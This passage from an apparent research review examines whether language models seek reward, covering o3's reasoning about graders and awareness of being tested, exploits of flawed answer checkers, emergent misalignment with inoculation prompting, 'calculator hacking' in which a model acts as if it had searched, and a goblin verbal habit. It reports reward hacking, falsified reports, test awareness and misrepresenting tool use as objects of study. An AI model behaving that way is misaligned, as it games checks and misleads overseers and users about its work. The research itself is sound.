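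In the coding style results, a model that wanted to write good code might have followed a grader's preferences because it saw the grader as an expert, without caring about the grader's approval. One of the synthetic documents describes graders as treating list comprehensions as a sign of expertise in Python. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for tone and length, and argue that any remaining differences can't explain changes between checkpoints or after hacking training, since all the models read the same documents. But hacking training could have made a model more inclined to treat graders as experts. Deference to expertise explains the broken promises less well, because a grader's indifference to honesty doesn't suggest expertise.

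Other limits affect all the results. The method assumes that a model fine-tuned on documents differs from the original in little besides the intended beliefs. The increase during training comes from one run of one model family, on fairly short tasks. A model that shows no gap may not be seeking reward, or it may not have recalled what the documents taught it.

The tests by Højmark and colleagues also can't distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as protection against being changed, since both would follow the grader. The chain runs from the moves through the glitch, points and reward to the policy's continued use. The method shows that a model's target is the reward or something later in the chain, but not which. Mallen proposes offering the model high reward for an act that would expose it, which is one way to narrow this down. The o3 results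 also don't meet the conditions of Turner's forecast, which requires a system to interfere with the reward signal itself.

### How reasoning about graders grew

A policy can pursue a grader's approval only if it represents the grader, and o3 reasoned about graders more often as its training went on. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the text the model writes while working on a problem. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, such as hidden tests or someone reading the transcript.

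During the capability training, the model began to remark more often in alignment tests that it was in one. The share of these tests with such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model never made that remark in capability tests, but it reasoned more about graders and oversight in general there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the task about falsifying reports, reasoning about graders and oversight became more common while the total amount of text stayed about the same. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could reach.

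Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments even as this reasoning increased. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, exploited its reward without any sign of reasoning about a scoring process. Someone who counted exploits to judge whether reward was the goal would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order.

Such reasoning is only weak evidence of a goal, because a model may not act on it. In one task, o3 reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start.

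The absence of such reasoning isn't good evidence either. In the task about falsifying reports, the reasoning appeared in 54.9 percent of samples at the late checkpoint and 2.7 percent in the released o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The later training may have given the model better motives, or taught it to leave out its thoughts about graders. In another task, which asks a model to fix software that cannot be fixed, the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

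Measurements inside a network can provide evidence that the model's text doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the network's activity away from it. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. So the representation had helped the model earn reward, contrary to an assumption in Turner's original argument about game-playing agents.

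### How far an exploit spreads

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes exploits more common. In its tests on coding and other tasks, every leading model exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. A higher rate of exploits is compatible with all four descriptions of the agent in the invented game, so the rate matters less than what else changes when a model learns an exploit.

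*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, separates a model's ability to find exploits from its inclination to use them. The researchers built a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. Some flaws are trivial, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain comment. Others let the submitted code alter the inputs that the checker uses to compute the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds.

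When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B both found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent. The models had become about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS had become much inclined to use them without being asked. EleutherAI's earlier attempts to teach Qwen models to hack by reinforcement learning went slowly, and it suspects that Qwen's weaker inclination is the reason.

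Both models learned from the same examples of exploits but generalized differently, perhaps because they had different habits to begin with. In the toy model of reward-seeking and critical diversity, this would be a difference in propensity, not skill. It also shows that we can infer little from a record of training about how a model will generalize.

The spread to new exploits, like the hard-coded answers in *Countdown-Code*, could come from a general habit of satisfying tests rather than a desire for reward. The 86-point gap in the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b is stronger evidence of such a desire, because it involves a grader preference unrelated to any exploit.

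### The same exploit under different instructions

How a model generalises from an exploit also depends on how it interprets the exploit. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, is the main study of this. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, it found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers don't want can make the model misbehave in situations unlike those it was trained on. The model seems to learn from the exploit that the grader's approval is separate from the real task, and that approval is what counts.

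A remedy called inoculation prompting changes the instructions during training but leaves the exploit and its reward in place. In the training prompt, developers ask the model to use the exploit or tell it that the exploit is acceptable, so the model earns its reward by following instructions. They leave the request out of the prompt when they use the model. This can reduce the wider misbehaviour, even though the model has practised the same exploit.

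A version of the one-move room shows one way this could work. As before, "left" pays 100 and the learning rate is 0.01. Let the logit of "left" be $u + v m$, where $u$ belongs to the room and $m$ is 1 if the prompt asks for "left". A language model already tends to follow instructions, so let $v$ start at 5 and everything else at zero. With no request, the agent plays "left" a quarter of the time, and the first reward raises $u$ by 0.75. With the request, it already plays "left" with probability

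$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} \approx 0.98$$

so the same reward raises $u$ by only 0.02. After that one reward, an agent trained without the request plays "left" 47.5 percent of the time when nobody asks for it, compared with 25.5 percent for an agent trained with the request. The instruction had already explained the move, so there was little for the update to add.

The protection weakens as training continues. After 1,000 rewarded runs with the request, the agent plays "left" about 75 percent of the time without the request, because each small update also changes $u$. Real networks are far more complicated, but inoculation prompting also seems to protect them only partly. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, which warns that common interventions can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only when the context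 contains a trigger.

In its metagaming study, OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 during its capability training and found none of the broader misbehaviour that the Anthropic researchers had found. This shows that a model can reason a great deal about graders without developing such misbehaviour. It doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because o3 rarely hacked successfully during that training.

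Instructions make it hard to infer a model's goal from its behaviour. Suppose two language models play the invented game, and the designers have told one to finish the level and the other to look for bugs. Both play left, left, jump, right and receive a reward of 100. The first may have learned to put the score above its instructions, while the second may have learned to follow them. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know not only the moves and the reward but also what each model had been asked to do, and then see how it acts when the request changes.

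### The browser as a calculator

Some rewarded behaviours have continued after release, when conversations no longer bring the model any immediate reward. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as a new form of reward hacking. They examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in them.

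The behavior still occurred with GPT-5.4, in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues had tried to predict the rate by giving the new model conversations from an earlier release and having it write the next reply. Their forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, too low by a factor of 21. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real software, and little from changes in what users asked. So the same model, given similar requests, apparently did this far more often with the real software than with the simulated version.

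The routine fits best of the four descriptions. A sum, together with some feature of the software, triggers a browser call, and the model continues as it would after a search. This is enough to explain the published rates. If the model's goal were to cause the glitch, that would mean it aimed to have a browser call recorded. Such a goal is possible, and if training rewarded browser use, it would also explain why the model acts as if it had searched. A goal of reward would require the model to believe that someone is giving credit for searches.

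Experiments could distinguish these explanations. If the model had a proper calculator and knew that browser calls earned no credit, it would keep using the browser for sums if it were following a routine, but stop if its goal were reward. If the browser stopped accepting sums, a model whose goal was to have a browser call on record would use it to search for something else, while one with only a routine would keep entering sums.

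### Goblins

The other case is a verbal habit and involves no tool or deception. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful.

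Responses in ChatGPT's Nerdy style made up 2.5 percent of all its responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nobody had intended this, so the creature words were an exploit of the scoring, though a very mild one.

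OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. This is the most useful fact in the case for identifying a goal, because a model whose goal was reward, and which could distinguish the prompts where mentioning goblins was rewarded, would have had no reason to mention them elsewhere. The spread fits much better with a stylistic habit that is triggered in more situations than the one where training rewarded it.

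The model might instead have had the goal of sounding playful. This is a better alternative than a goal of mentioning goblins, because playfulness is an effect of the words, while a goal of mentioning goblins only redescribes the routine. OpenAI found that the habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which fits a goal of sounding playful and a set of verbal habits equally well. A test could ask for a playful answer and forbid creatures. A model that aimed at playfulness should then be playful in some other way.

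OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured goblins, yet GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. This is weaker evidence of a habit outlasting its reward than it would be in a frozen policy, because GPT-5.5 was a new model. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the example answers used to train it contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which reward makes a phrase more common, the model's own answers become examples for further training, and imitation makes the phrase more common still. GPT-5.5 could therefore have picked up the habit by copying, without being rewarded for it. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool.
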